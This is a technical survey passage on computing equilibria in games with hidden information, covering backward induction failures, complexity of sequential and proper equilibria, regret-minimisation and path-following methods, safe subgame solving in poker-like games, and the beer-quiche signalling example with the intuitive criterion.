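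Suppose first that Player 2 sees Player 1's choice. She guesses H after H and T after T, so Player 1 gets 0 whatever he does, and one backward pass solves the game.

Now suppose the choice is hidden, so Player 2's two nodes form one information set. If she gives H probability *p*, guessing H is worth *p* to her and guessing T is worth 1 − *p*. The pass stops here because her best guess depends on *p*, which comes from Player 1's mix at a move the pass has not reached yet. His mix in turn depends on her guess, so the dependence is circular.

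The conditions can instead be solved together. If *p* were above 1/2, Player 2 would guess H, and Player 1 would then choose T, which makes *p* zero. If *p* were below 1/2, she would guess T, and he would choose H, which makes *p* one. So *p* must be 1/2. Player 1 mixes only if H and T give him the same expected payoff. When she guesses H with probability *q*, his expected payoff is 2(1 − *q*) from H and *q* from T, which are equal when *q* = 2/3. In the only equilibrium, Player 1 plays H half the time and Player 2 guesses H two thirds of the time. His expected payoff is 2/3 and hers is 1/2.

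This difficulty arises because at *p* = 1/2 every guess is a best response for Player 2, but only one mix of guesses keeps Player 1 willing to randomise, so her behaviour depends on his payoffs. If an unguessed H paid him 3 instead of 2, she would have to guess H with probability 3/4, although her own payoffs would not change. Off-path beliefs are not involved, since play always reaches her information set and Bayes' rule gives her belief.

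The backward pass still fails if we write down Player 2's best guess for every *p* and then let Player 1 pick the *p* he likes best. This solves a different game, in which Player 2 learns *p* before she guesses. In that game he would set *p* just below 1/2, she would guess T, and he would get almost 1. In the actual game she can't see *p*, so if she were going to guess T, he would choose H every time.

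### Backward induction over whole subgames

Suppose Player 1 can quit before the guessing game for a payoff of 1/2. If he stays, he knows where he is, so his next node starts a subgame. An analyst can solve the guessing game on its own, replace it with an end node that gives 2/3 to Player 1 and 1/2 to Player 2, and continue backwards. Player 1 then stays, because 2/3 is more than 1/2.

Game theorists had used this method for decades without a general proof. Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, calls it a "folk algorithm" and gives a general proof. He arranges the starting nodes of all the subgames in a tree of their own. The analyst picks any subgames that don't overlap, replaces each with the payoffs of one of its subgame-perfect equilibria, records the strategies, and repeats the step on the smaller game. To find every solution, the analyst has to do this for each equilibrium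 of each subgame. If any subgame has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, the whole game has none either.

The proof takes some work because the smaller game is not a subgame of the original, so the definition of subgame perfection does not cover it. Kaminski shows that the two methods select the same strategy profiles. This holds for all strategies that involve no randomising, even in games with infinitely many actions or no last move, and for randomised strategies under conditions that limit how much players randomise. He also corrects the method in Fudenberg and Tirole's textbook, which replaces a subgame with the payoffs of any of its Nash equilibria. The equilibrium has to be subgame perfect, because the subgame may contain smaller subgames.

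*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) turns the procedure into a program for finite games. The program finds every subgame and solves those nearest the end with an ordinary method for finding Nash equilibria. It then moves up a level, keeps the solved parts fixed, and works only on the remaining information sets. Apart from the time the Nash method takes, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

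They tested it on a bargaining game and on a game derived from the card game Goofspiel, in which players choose actions over several rounds with random events in between. They measured regret, the amount players could gain by changing strategy, in the subgame where it was largest. The program's solutions had about a thousand times less regret than an ordinary Nash method's in the bargaining game and about ten times less in the card game, so the Nash method did not find subgame-perfect play in either.

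The procedure does nothing for the hidden entry game, where the first step is already the whole problem.

Another response keeps the backward pass but gives up the exact prediction. *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, by Catonini and Penta, proposes backwards rationalizability, which an analyst can compute by working backwards in games with hidden moves. Rationalizability in general keeps every action that is best under some belief, even if the belief is wrong. This removes the threat in the hidden entry game. In the guessing game it rules out nothing, because each guess is best under some belief and each choice is best against some expected guess. Getting the probabilities 1/2 and 2/3 requires beliefs to match strategies, which makes the problem circular.

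### How hard is the simultaneous problem?

The amount of computation needed depends on the number of players and whether the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The table gives the results for finite games with perfect recall.

| Class of game | Result |
|---|---|
| Perfect information | Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time |
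| Two players, zero-sum | Polynomial-time algorithms find exact sequential, perfect and proper equilibria |
| Two players, other payoffs | Finding a sequential equilibrium is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium |
| Three or more players | Approximating a sequential or perfect equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete, like approximating a Nash equilibrium |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game tree. PPAD and FIXPₐ are classes of problems in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class.

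Zero-sum games are easier to solve partly because of a change of variables called the sequence form. In the stop-or-go game, the payoff *g* × (0.5 − 1.5*r*) had a false peak. Let *w*ₐ be the probability of the whole sequence "go on, then *a*", and *w*_b that of "go on, then *b*". The payoff becomes −*w*ₐ + 0.5*w*_b, which is linear. A player who starts from stopping can now gain by raising *w*_b a little, so the false peak is gone. For a two-player zero-sum game, the whole problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, with about one variable per action in the tree rather than one per complete plan.

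The sequence form loses some information, though. If the player stops, *w*ₐ and *w*_b are both zero, so dividing one by their sum to recover her later choice gives zero over zero. Bayes' rule has the same problem, and algorithms for the stronger concepts use the same remedy, which is to add small mistakes and track the ratio as the mistakes shrink.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a small example. A player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go in, where she chooses between G for 1 and B for 0. If each worse action has ε times the probability of the better one, she goes in with probability ε/(1 + ε), and goes in and then chooses G with probability ε/(1 + ε)². Both probabilities approach 0 as ε shrinks, but the ratio of the second to the first tends to 1, so she would choose G if she went in.

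Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for sequential equilibrium in zero-sum games in 2006, and one for extensive-form perfect equilibrium followed in 2017. Ganzfried's November 2026 result concerns a still stricter concept, extensive-form proper equilibrium. A proper equilibrium assumes that players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. In the extensive-form version, a player compares the actions at an information set while everything else stays fixed, including the player's own later choices.

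The best response under Ganzfried's restrictions uses three actions of different value in the proportions 1 : ε : ε². A direct description would list every possible ranking of the actions. For ten actions, that is 3,628,800 rankings, while his version uses a square table of 100 extra variables. The algorithm then finds a form of the solution that stays valid for every small enough ε, so it can take the limit exactly. It outputs a fraction for every action, even at information sets that play never reaches.

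In some games with three or more players, every equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so a computer can only approximate one. It can look for strategies close to an actual equilibrium, or for strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, which may be far from any equilibrium. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, proved that the first task is FIXPₐ-complete for sequential and perfect equilibrium, and that a version of the second is PPAD-complete. For sequential equilibrium, the first result covers the beliefs as well as the strategies.

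The same bounds hold for plain Nash equilibrium in games where everyone moves once and simultaneously, so requiring perfection does not increase the complexity. The difficulty comes from the circularity in the guessing game, which already arises with a single simultaneous move. Requiring optimal play off the path, and beliefs that support it, adds no further difficulty of this kind. Etessami's proof uses Selten's agent normal form. He builds a continuous function whose fixed points are equilibria with small mistakes, and shows that a short list of additions, multiplications and comparisons can compute this function, even though the agent normal form itself would be far too large to write out.

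In an earlier proof sketch for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium, Constantinos Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou wrongly assumed that any strategy profile determines a probability distribution at every information set. They have since found a fix.

Checking an equilibrium can be harder than finding one. Testing whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium is easy, but deciding whether a given profile is perfect is NP-hard in three-player games with simultaneous moves. A fast method for it would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

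### Every sequential equilibrium at once

Most of these algorithms stop after finding one equilibrium, but an analyst may want to find them all, for example to see whether every equilibrium rules out a threat. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) writes both sequential rationality and consistency as polynomial conditions, using a method by Kohlberg and Reny for consistency.

The idea is to compare two nodes in the same information set. Along any fully mixed sequence, the ratio of their beliefs equals the ratio of the probabilities of the moves that lead to them, and moves they share cancel. In the three-player game with the strategies (L, B, *l*), Player 3's nodes differ only in whether Player 2 played T or B. The equation is

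(belief in T) × (probability of B) = (belief in B) × (probability of T).

Player 2 plays B for certain, so the right side is zero and the belief in T must be zero too. This one equation replaces a check of every possible sequence of mistakes. Equations with longer products express the links between several information sets, or between several nodes of one set, such as the rule for pairs of deviators in Milchtaich's five-player example.

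Finding all the equations means considering up to 3^*M* cases, where *M* is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of nodes that share an information set. The three-player game has six actions and one such pair, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 cases. Only T and B matter for consistency, so the other four actions can be dropped, which leaves 27 cases. A standard algebra routine then solves the whole system, but its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

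*Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* reports that the program handles Selten's horse and small signalling games, and lists three-card Kuhn poker as a goal for later improvements. Although the program is limited to small games, its answers are exact and complete. It describes infinite families of equilibria with formulas and can leave some payoffs as unknowns, so one run solves a whole class of games.

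### Following a path to an equilibrium

A third approach starts from an easy problem and gradually changes it into the hard one. In the best-known version, players choose better actions more often but not always. The odds of one action against another are e^(λ*d*), where *d* is the difference in their expected payoffs and λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 players choose every action with equal probability, so there is nothing to solve. A computer then raises λ in small steps and corrects the solution after each step.

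| λ in the guessing game | Player 1 plays H | Player 2 guesses H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Player 1 first leans towards H because it has a higher payoff when unguessed, and Player 2 then guesses H more often. The method needs no backward pass because it adjusts both players' strategies together. It also handles unreached information sets, since every action has positive probability for any finite λ. If players make a separate noisy choice at each information set, the limit is a sequential equilibrium. Theodore Turocy wrote a program on this principle for Gambit, a free collection of game theory software. In practice, small probabilities cause problems. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* describes the program as numerically unstable, and Cao and Dang say that it can have difficulty reaching the desired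 accuracy.

Cao and Dang's own method adds to the payoffs a term that rewards mixing, so the problem at each information set has one solution and the path is smooth. It follows their characterisation of sequential equilibrium, in which the number that controls mistakes goes to zero first, followed by the number that measures how far choices may fall short of the best.

Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, combine path-following with the sequence form, so that the number of unknowns no longer grows as fast as the number of complete plans. However, their method looks for normal-form perfect equilibria, which allow for mistakes in choosing a complete plan, not in each separate move. Etessami notes that such an equilibrium need not even be subgame perfect.

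### Learning strategies and beliefs together

PBE-CFR, from *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, reaches an equilibrium by repeated play. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for games such as poker, to Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium with its plausibility order. It works for two players as follows:

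1. Every information set starts with equal probabilities for all actions and equal beliefs in all nodes.
2. At each information set, the program calculates what each action would pay under the current beliefs, and subtracts what the current mix pays. The difference is the action's regret, which the program adds to a running total.
3. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.
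4. The program recalculates the beliefs. If the new strategies reach an information set, it uses Bayes' rule. If they don't, it builds the plausibility order that the strategies imply, and divides the belief equally among the most plausible nodes.
5. After the last round, the program averages the strategies over all rounds and calculates the beliefs from the average.

In the guessing game, both players begin by choosing H with probability 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 from H, 1/2 from T and 3/4 from his mix, so in round 2 he plays H. Player 2's belief in H is now 1, and she regrets having guessed T half the time, so in round 3 she guesses H. Player 1 then regrets not having played T, and in round 4 he mixes equally again. The players keep cycling forever, but their average probabilities of choosing H approach 1/2 for Player 1 and 2/3 for Player 2.

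Ordinary CFR would do the same here, because play always reaches both information sets. Off the path, the two methods differ. Ordinary CFR multiplies regret by the probability that chance and the other players lead play to the information set, so an incumbent whose market nobody enters would have no regret about planning to fight. PBE-CFR leaves out this factor and weights the nodes by belief instead, so a bad plan keeps building up regret even at information sets that play never reaches.

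For two-player zero-sum games, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* gives a guarantee. After *T* rounds, the regret at an information set is at most

(range of payoffs) × (number of actions) / √*T*.

The one-shot deviation principle then extends the result from single actions to whole plans.

Dividing beliefs equally is a weak point in this argument because it can violate the principle's condition on updating. In the version of the stop-or-go game with news along the way, that condition requires a player who plans to stop to have a later belief in H of 3/4, but equal division gives 1/2. The last step reduces the problem because the average includes the first round, in which every action had positive probability, so Bayes' rule can supply the final beliefs everywhere. But the regrets that shaped the strategies still came from the earlier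 beliefs.

The experiments measured regret directly in the final assessments, so they don't depend on this step. They used about 2,000 games based on a variant of Goofspiel in which neither player sees the random event before moving. These games are not zero-sum, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The table shows the largest regret at any information set, averaged over the games. Payoffs in these games are around 10.

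| Rounds | Games with four actions and outcomes | Games with five |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These errors are about a thousandth of a typical payoff. For comparison, a payoff range of 30 with four actions and 500 rounds would put the zero-sum bound above 5. But more rounds help surprisingly little. If regret shrank in proportion to 1/√*T*, ten times as many rounds would cut it by about 68%, but it fell by only 30% in the smaller games and 15% in the larger ones. The method gets close to an equilibrium quickly, but the figures don't show whether it would ever reach one. It took longer than ordinary CFR, but less than ten times as long.

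Konicki and colleagues developed both programs for games too large to write down as a tree. They build a small model of such a game, solve it, use machine learning to find a good reply to the solution in a simulator of the full game, add that reply to the model and repeat. The type of equilibrium used to solve the model matters because each new reply is a response to that equilibrium. In the bargaining game, models built from subgame-perfect equilibria approached an equilibrium of the full game faster than those built from Nash equilibria, when the model grew at a moderate rate. Perfect Bayesian equilibria gave no clear advantage over Nash equilibria in the bargaining game, but mostly did better in the Goofspiel game. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* suggests that the results differ because of what players can observe. Bargainers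 can reveal their private signals early, after which most information sets in the model have one node, while in the Goofspiel game Player 2 never sees Player 1's current move.

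## Can one part of the game be solved on its own?

Under perfect information, the best play from a position depends only on that position and what can follow it, so a program can work on one part of a game and ignore the rest. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, point out that this saves a lot of memory, because cutting a tree of *S* positions halfway to its end leaves pieces of about √*S* positions, which a program can solve one at a time. Researchers used this property to solve checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker, has only 9 × 10¹⁷, but in 2013 nobody had solved it. The best algorithms had to store the whole strategy, which would have taken hundreds of terabytes.

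Researchers have since essentially solved limit hold'em too, but only by treating it as a whole. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a much smaller game to show why hidden information makes it hard to solve parts of a game separately.

### The coin game

Chance flips a fair coin, and only Player 1 sees how it lands. He can sell the coin or play. Selling gives him 0.5 if the coin shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. If he plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 gets 1 if the guess is wrong and −1 if it is right. The game is zero-sum.

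Suppose Player 2 guesses heads with probability *x*. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| Coin | Sell | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 1 − 2*x* |
| Tails | −0.5 | 2*x* − 1 |

If *x* is below 1/4, Player 1 does best to play with heads and sell with tails, and he wins 1/4 − *x* on average. If *x* is above 1/4, he does best to sell with heads and play with tails, and he wins *x* − 1/4 on average. Only *x* = 1/4 holds him to an average of zero. Player 2 can't do better than that, because Player 1 can average zero by always selling.

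If we swap the sale prices, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, the same calculation gives *x* = 3/4. The guessing part has the same moves and payoffs as before, and Player 2 can see the same things. She doesn't move after a sale, but the sale prices still determine how she should guess, because Player 1 compares them with what he can expect from playing.

### One belief, many best responses

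As in the earlier guessing game, Player 2 is willing to randomise only at a belief of 1/2, where every guess is a best response. If Player 1 never plays, Player 2's information set is off the path, but her belief there must still be 1/2 for randomising to be sequentially rational.

This belief is the same for both sets of sale prices, so she can't use it to determine whether to guess heads a quarter or three quarters of the time. If she guesses heads half the time, she is still making a best response to the equilibrium belief. But Player 1 can then sell with heads for 0.5 and play with tails for an expected payoff of 0, so she loses 0.25 on average.

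Guessing evenly satisfies sequential rationality at the guesser's information set, but it can't be part of an equilibrium because the condition then fails at Player 1's information sets. Checking the condition at one information set therefore isn't enough to find a player's equilibrium strategy.

The same gap can appear between two information sets of one player. In an example from *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020), Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. Both players then see a random event that determines at which of two information sets Player 2 makes her own choice. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Player 2 breaks even on average as long as her probabilities of choosing heads at the two sets average 1/2. In one equilibrium she chooses heads at the first set and tails at the second, and in another she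 does the reverse. A program that takes its move at each set from a different equilibrium may choose heads at both and always lose to an opponent who chooses heads.

Under perfect information this can't happen. Šustr and colleagues prove that a program does as well as an equilibrium strategy if each of its moves agrees with some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, adds that the counterexample works for every stricter notion of subgame perfection with hidden moves. The problem also affects a published algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling. It solves the game afresh at each information set, favouring the part around that set, so it can settle on a different equilibrium each time. In tests on two small games, opponents could exploit the combined strategy.

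### What takes the place of a subgame

A subgame in Selten's sense starts at a single node, so almost no point in a poker hand can start one. Burch and colleagues let a subgame start at many nodes. It must contain everything that follows them, and if a player can't tell two nodes apart, it must contain both or neither, even when that player isn't about to move. The part of the coin game after "play" is a subgame in this sense, with one starting node for each side of the coin.

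In most games, an analyst can find such a part by collecting all the nodes consistent with what everyone has seen. These nodes form a public state. In poker, the nodes in a public state share the same bets and cards on the table, and they include every possible pair of private hands.

The analysis must include more than the nodes that the player to move considers possible. Schmid illustrates this with a game that has four possible deals, in which both players get an ace, both get a king, both get a queen, or the first gets a king and the second an ace. If the first player has an ace, he knows that the second does too. But she can't tell whether he has an ace or a king, and if he had a king, he would have to consider that she might have one as well. The analysis therefore has to cover kings, even though he knows that both players have aces. It can leave out queens, although no public event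 excludes them. In ordinary poker, this chain of reasoning leads to every hand in the public state.

The analyst also needs to know how likely each starting node is. Players can base their choices only on what they know, so the probability of a node is the product of one factor for chance and one for each player. Two-player hold'em has about 1.6 million possible pairs of private hands, but each player has only 1,326 possible hands, so two lists of 1,326 numbers describe everything the players' strategies contribute to these probabilities.

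A public state with a distribution for each player is a well-defined game, because chance can deal the starting nodes with the right probabilities. Solving it gives a separate value for each starting information set. In the coin game, playing is worth different amounts to Player 1 with heads and with tails, and he compares each amount with a different sale price. Averaging the two amounts loses the information that determines how Player 2 should guess.

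### Why fixed beliefs are unsafe

Programs that play large games usually begin with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game that often comes from solving a simplified version. During play, they try to improve the blueprint for the part of the game they have reached. The simplest way is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each starting node, and solve the rest as a separate game.

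Researchers call this method unsafe because it can raise the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against it than against an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm give an example with a poor blueprint for the coin game. Player 1 plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays Player 1 the same 1 as a wrong guess. Under the blueprint, the coin is heads with probability 3/5 after Player 1 plays, so the unsafe method has Player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling with heads for 0.5 and playing with tails for 1. He then wins 0.75 on average, compared with at most 0.5 against the blueprint.

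A better blueprint doesn't remove the problem. Even with the exact equilibrium belief, every guess is equally good, so the method could choose any of them. A small error, such as a belief of 0.51 for heads, makes it always guess the same side.

### Gadget games

Burch and colleagues found a way to solve a part of a game without fixing the opponent's past. They add a choice for the opponent at the start, a construction that later researchers call a gadget game:

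1. For each information set from which the opponent can enter the public state, calculate the most he could get from there on against the blueprint. In the coin game, this outside value is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails.
2. Let chance choose the starting node, using only the probabilities of chance and the program's own earlier moves. The opponent's earlier strategy doesn't enter the calculation.
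3. Let the opponent see his own information and either take the outside value or enter the subgame.
4. Solve this new game and use the program's part of the solution.

The program could play its blueprint in the new game, and then the opponent would gain nothing by entering. A solution must do at least as well, so it gives the opponent no more than his outside value at any starting information set. Changing his earlier moves doesn't help him, because none of these sets has become more valuable to him. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the blueprint.

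In the coin game, any plan that guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time solves the gadget game. To choose among these plans, Schmid and his colleagues developed the max-margin method. A margin is how much the new strategy lowers the opponent's value at one starting information set, and the method maximizes the smallest margin.

The equilibrium plan, guessing heads a quarter of the time, is not a solution because it raises the value of playing with heads from 0 to 0.5. This increase would be harmless, since Player 1 can already get 0.5 by selling. Brown and Sandholm allow for such increases by adding to the outside value whatever the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. They call this amount a gift, and here it is 0.5 for heads and 0 for tails. If the same gift could be used in several subgames, it has to be split among them, because the combined increases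 might otherwise make it worthwhile for the opponent to enter.

| Method | Player 2's plan | Average loss to the best opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Heads 1/2, tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | Always heads | 0.75 |
| Gadget game | Heads at least 1/2, tails at least 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Max-margin | Heads 5/8, tails 3/8 | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with gifts | Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.25 |
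| Equilibrium | Heads 1/4, tails 3/4 | 0 |

Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on simplified versions of no-limit hold'em small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The blueprints grouped similar card situations and treated those in each group as identical, and more groups gave a better blueprint. The table shows exploitability in one of the games, measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand.

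| Method | 200 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 396.8 |
| Gadget game | 179.6 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 18.8 |

Unsafe solving did better than these safe methods in eight of the nine settings they tried, but in the ninth it made a good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. Their program Libratus used the techniques to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em in January 2017.

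A program can repeat the procedure each time it has to move. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as the counterpart of search in chess programs. Each step needs only the probabilities of the program's own possible hands and the opponent's value for each of his possible hands from the step before.

### The gadget game has unreached positions too

In the coin game, the blueprint is a solution to the gadget game, so Player 2 may still forfeit a quarter of the time, even though guessing is never worse. Player 1 can always take his outside value. If he does, play never reaches Player 2's information set, and Nash equilibrium places few limits on her plan there. The hidden entry game has the same weakness, where the incumbent could threaten to fight because the entrant stayed out.

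In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show how much can depend on which solution a program picks. In one example, chance picks one of three situations with equal probability, and a program and its opponent choose heads or tails at the same time. The program knows only whether it is in the first situation, and the opponent knows only whether it is in the third. In the second and third situations, the program gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. In the first, it gets 2 for a match, 1 for heads against tails and 0 for tails against heads.

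In equilibrium, the program chooses heads with probability 2/3 in the first situation and 1/2 in the others, and its expected payoff is 7/9. Suppose its blueprint always chooses tails in the first situation. If the opponent chooses heads in the first two situations, the program gets 0, 1/2 and 1/2 in the three situations. Its average payoff is then 1/3, which is 4/9 less than in equilibrium.

If the opponent takes its outside option in the gadget game, the program gets an average of 1/4 over the first two situations. If the opponent enters and the program mixes evenly in the second situation, the program gets at least 1/4 on average, whatever it plans for the first. The opponent therefore loses nothing by staying out, and the program's plan for the first situation has no effect on its payoff. The blueprint and the equilibrium strategy both solve the gadget game, although the blueprint loses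 4/9 in the full game and the equilibrium strategy loses nothing.

The remedy uses Selten's idea of mistakes. The opponent enters the subgame by accident with a tiny probability, so the program needs a sensible plan everywhere it might have to play. If accidental entry is equally likely from each of the opponent's information sets in the example, the program must choose heads with probability 2/3 in the first situation, which eliminates its loss. Kubíček and colleagues call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. It is weaker than the Kreps-Wilson concept and easier to compute, because mistakes occur only at the choices that the gadget adds. They prove that for every Nash solution, some refined solution gives the opponent an equal or lower value at every starting information set.

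An analyst still has to decide how likely each mistake is. Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the opponent would reach his information sets under the blueprint. Unsafe solving relies on these probabilities completely, but here they only help to choose among solutions that are already safe.

They tested this on small versions of Goofspiel, Liar's dice and a simplified poker called Leduc hold'em. For each game they made 25 blueprints by stopping a standard algorithm at different points, and generated another 20 at random. They then solved every subgame at a chosen depth and calculated the exploitability of the combined strategy.

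- The refinement never raised exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than 50% compared with the unrefined solutions.
- The original gadget game gained more from it than the max-margin version. In Leduc hold'em, the refined original did better than refined max-margin, although many researchers had thought max-margin strictly superior.
- Unsafe solving worked well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. The original gadget with blueprint-based mistakes performed about as well as unsafe solving, or better, and kept the guarantee.

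The methods were compared in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, where programs had to estimate the value of positions beyond a fixed depth. Each method's score was its win rate against its toughest opponent among the others. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and max-margin did badly, but the order reversed in Liar's dice. Only the original gadget with blueprint-based mistakes did well in both.

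The refinement can't make up for bad outside values. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the blueprint always plays rock. An opponent who has chosen scissors then has an outside value of −1, and the program can keep him from doing better only by always playing rock. It has to keep this bad strategy to guard against a choice no sensible opponent would make. In the coin game, mistakes based on the blueprint stop Player 2 from forfeiting, but she then guesses heads three quarters of the time and still loses 0.5 to the best opponent.

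### Leaving out most of what is common knowledge

A public state in hold'em is small enough to list, but in some games the chain of what each player thinks the other might know is almost endless. In dark chess, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to, and a single information set can contain ten million positions. The opponent's possible views of all those positions can include 10¹⁴ or more. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, therefore keep only the positions that the program still considers possible and hold its strategy fixed everywhere else. This can be unsafe. Suppose a player learns a random number from 1 to 100 and then plays matching pennies, with a blueprint that chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number. At each number, the method treats the other 99 as fixed and always chooses tails to offset the overall excess of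 heads, so the player ends up choosing tails every time. The program can make the method safe by adding each solution to its blueprint and using it only from the next game on. Even without that precaution, the method lowered exploitability in all nine of the more realistic games tested, for example from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's dice. The paper's dark chess program beat a simpler program by 59.5 to 40.5 but lost 9–1 to the top-rated human. A later program that also solves subgames plays dark chess at a superhuman level.

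Another approach keeps the gadget game but never writes it down. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, sample starting positions and play them out with a neural network that continues to learn during the game. A small temporary network represents the opponent's choice between entering and taking the outside value. They also study learning rules that penalise a strategy for moving away from the blueprint. If the blueprint's exploitability is *e*, the penalty has strength η and no payoff exceeds *R* in size, the exploitability after learning over the whole game is at most

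*e* + *R* × √(4*e*/η).

A good blueprint therefore can't get much worse, even without a gadget game. But the bound doesn't cover a program that relearns each subgame separately, because small losses in many subgames can add up. In Battleship, where the subgames are too large to list, a program that learned during play won more than 80% of its games against an opponent that didn't.

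## Which implausible equilibria survive?

Under perfect information and generic payoffs, subgame perfection leaves exactly one solution. When moves are hidden, sequential equilibrium can leave several, and some of them are hard to believe. Van Damme reports a theorem by Kreps and Wilson that almost all payoffs give a game finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes, though there may be more than one. Consistency doesn't always narrow them down, because it restricts beliefs only through the structure of the tree and the strategies, not through what a player could have hoped to gain by deviating.

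### Beer or quiche

The best-known example is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and acts, and another sees the action and responds. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only he knows which. He has beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight a duel with him. She gets 1 for duelling a weak opponent or not duelling a strong one, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 gets 1 for having his preferred breakfast, which is beer if he is strong and quiche if he is weak, plus 2 if there is no duel.

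| Player 1's type | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two types can't choose different breakfasts in equilibrium. Player 2 would duel only the weak type, who could then avoid the duel by switching.

In one equilibrium both types drink beer. Player 2 learns nothing from breakfast, so she expects 0.9 from sparing Player 1 and 0.1 from duelling, and she spares him. She would duel anyone who ate quiche, so neither type wants to switch. In the other equilibrium both types eat quiche, and Player 2 would duel anyone who drank beer. The strong type gets 2 from quiche and would get only 1 from beer.

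Duelling a beer drinker is optimal if Player 2 thinks the drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2. Such a belief is consistent. Suppose the weak type drinks beer by mistake with probability 9/*n* and the strong type with probability 1/*n*. Since there are nine strong types for each weak one, a beer drinker is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the strong type's mistake has probability 1/*n*² instead, Player 2 becomes certain that the drinker is weak as *n* grows. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on any player being indifferent between actions, so it survives small changes to every payoff.

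But the belief is strange, because only the strong type could gain by drinking beer. The strong type gets 2 in this equilibrium and could get 3 from beer, while the weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2.

### The intuitive criterion

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this reasoning into a test, the intuitive criterion, in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). An analyst applies it to an equilibrium as follows:

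1. Take a signal that nobody sends in the equilibrium. Find the types who would do worse by sending it than they do in the equilibrium, even if the receiver gave the reply they liked best among those that are optimal under some belief.
2. Require the receiver to give these types probability zero, provided that at least one other type remains.
3. Reject the equilibrium if a remaining type would gain by sending the signal, whichever optimal reply the receiver then chose.

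In the quiche equilibrium, the unused signal is beer. Step 1 removes the weak type, so Player 2 must believe that a beer drinker is strong, and she spares him. The strong type then gets 3 instead of 2 by drinking beer, so the equilibrium fails. In the beer equilibrium, the unused signal is quiche, and the strong type can't gain from it. Player 2 therefore concludes that a quiche eater is weak and duels him. The weak type would get 1 instead of 2 by eating quiche, so the equilibrium passes.

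Game theorists have proposed stricter tests of the same kind. Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, defined divine equilibrium, which further restricts beliefs after unused signals. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Cho and Sobel (1990) use a related restriction. A theorem by Kohlberg and Mertens guarantees that some sequential equilibrium satisfies their restriction in generic signalling games.

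### What should Player 2 conclude from quiche?

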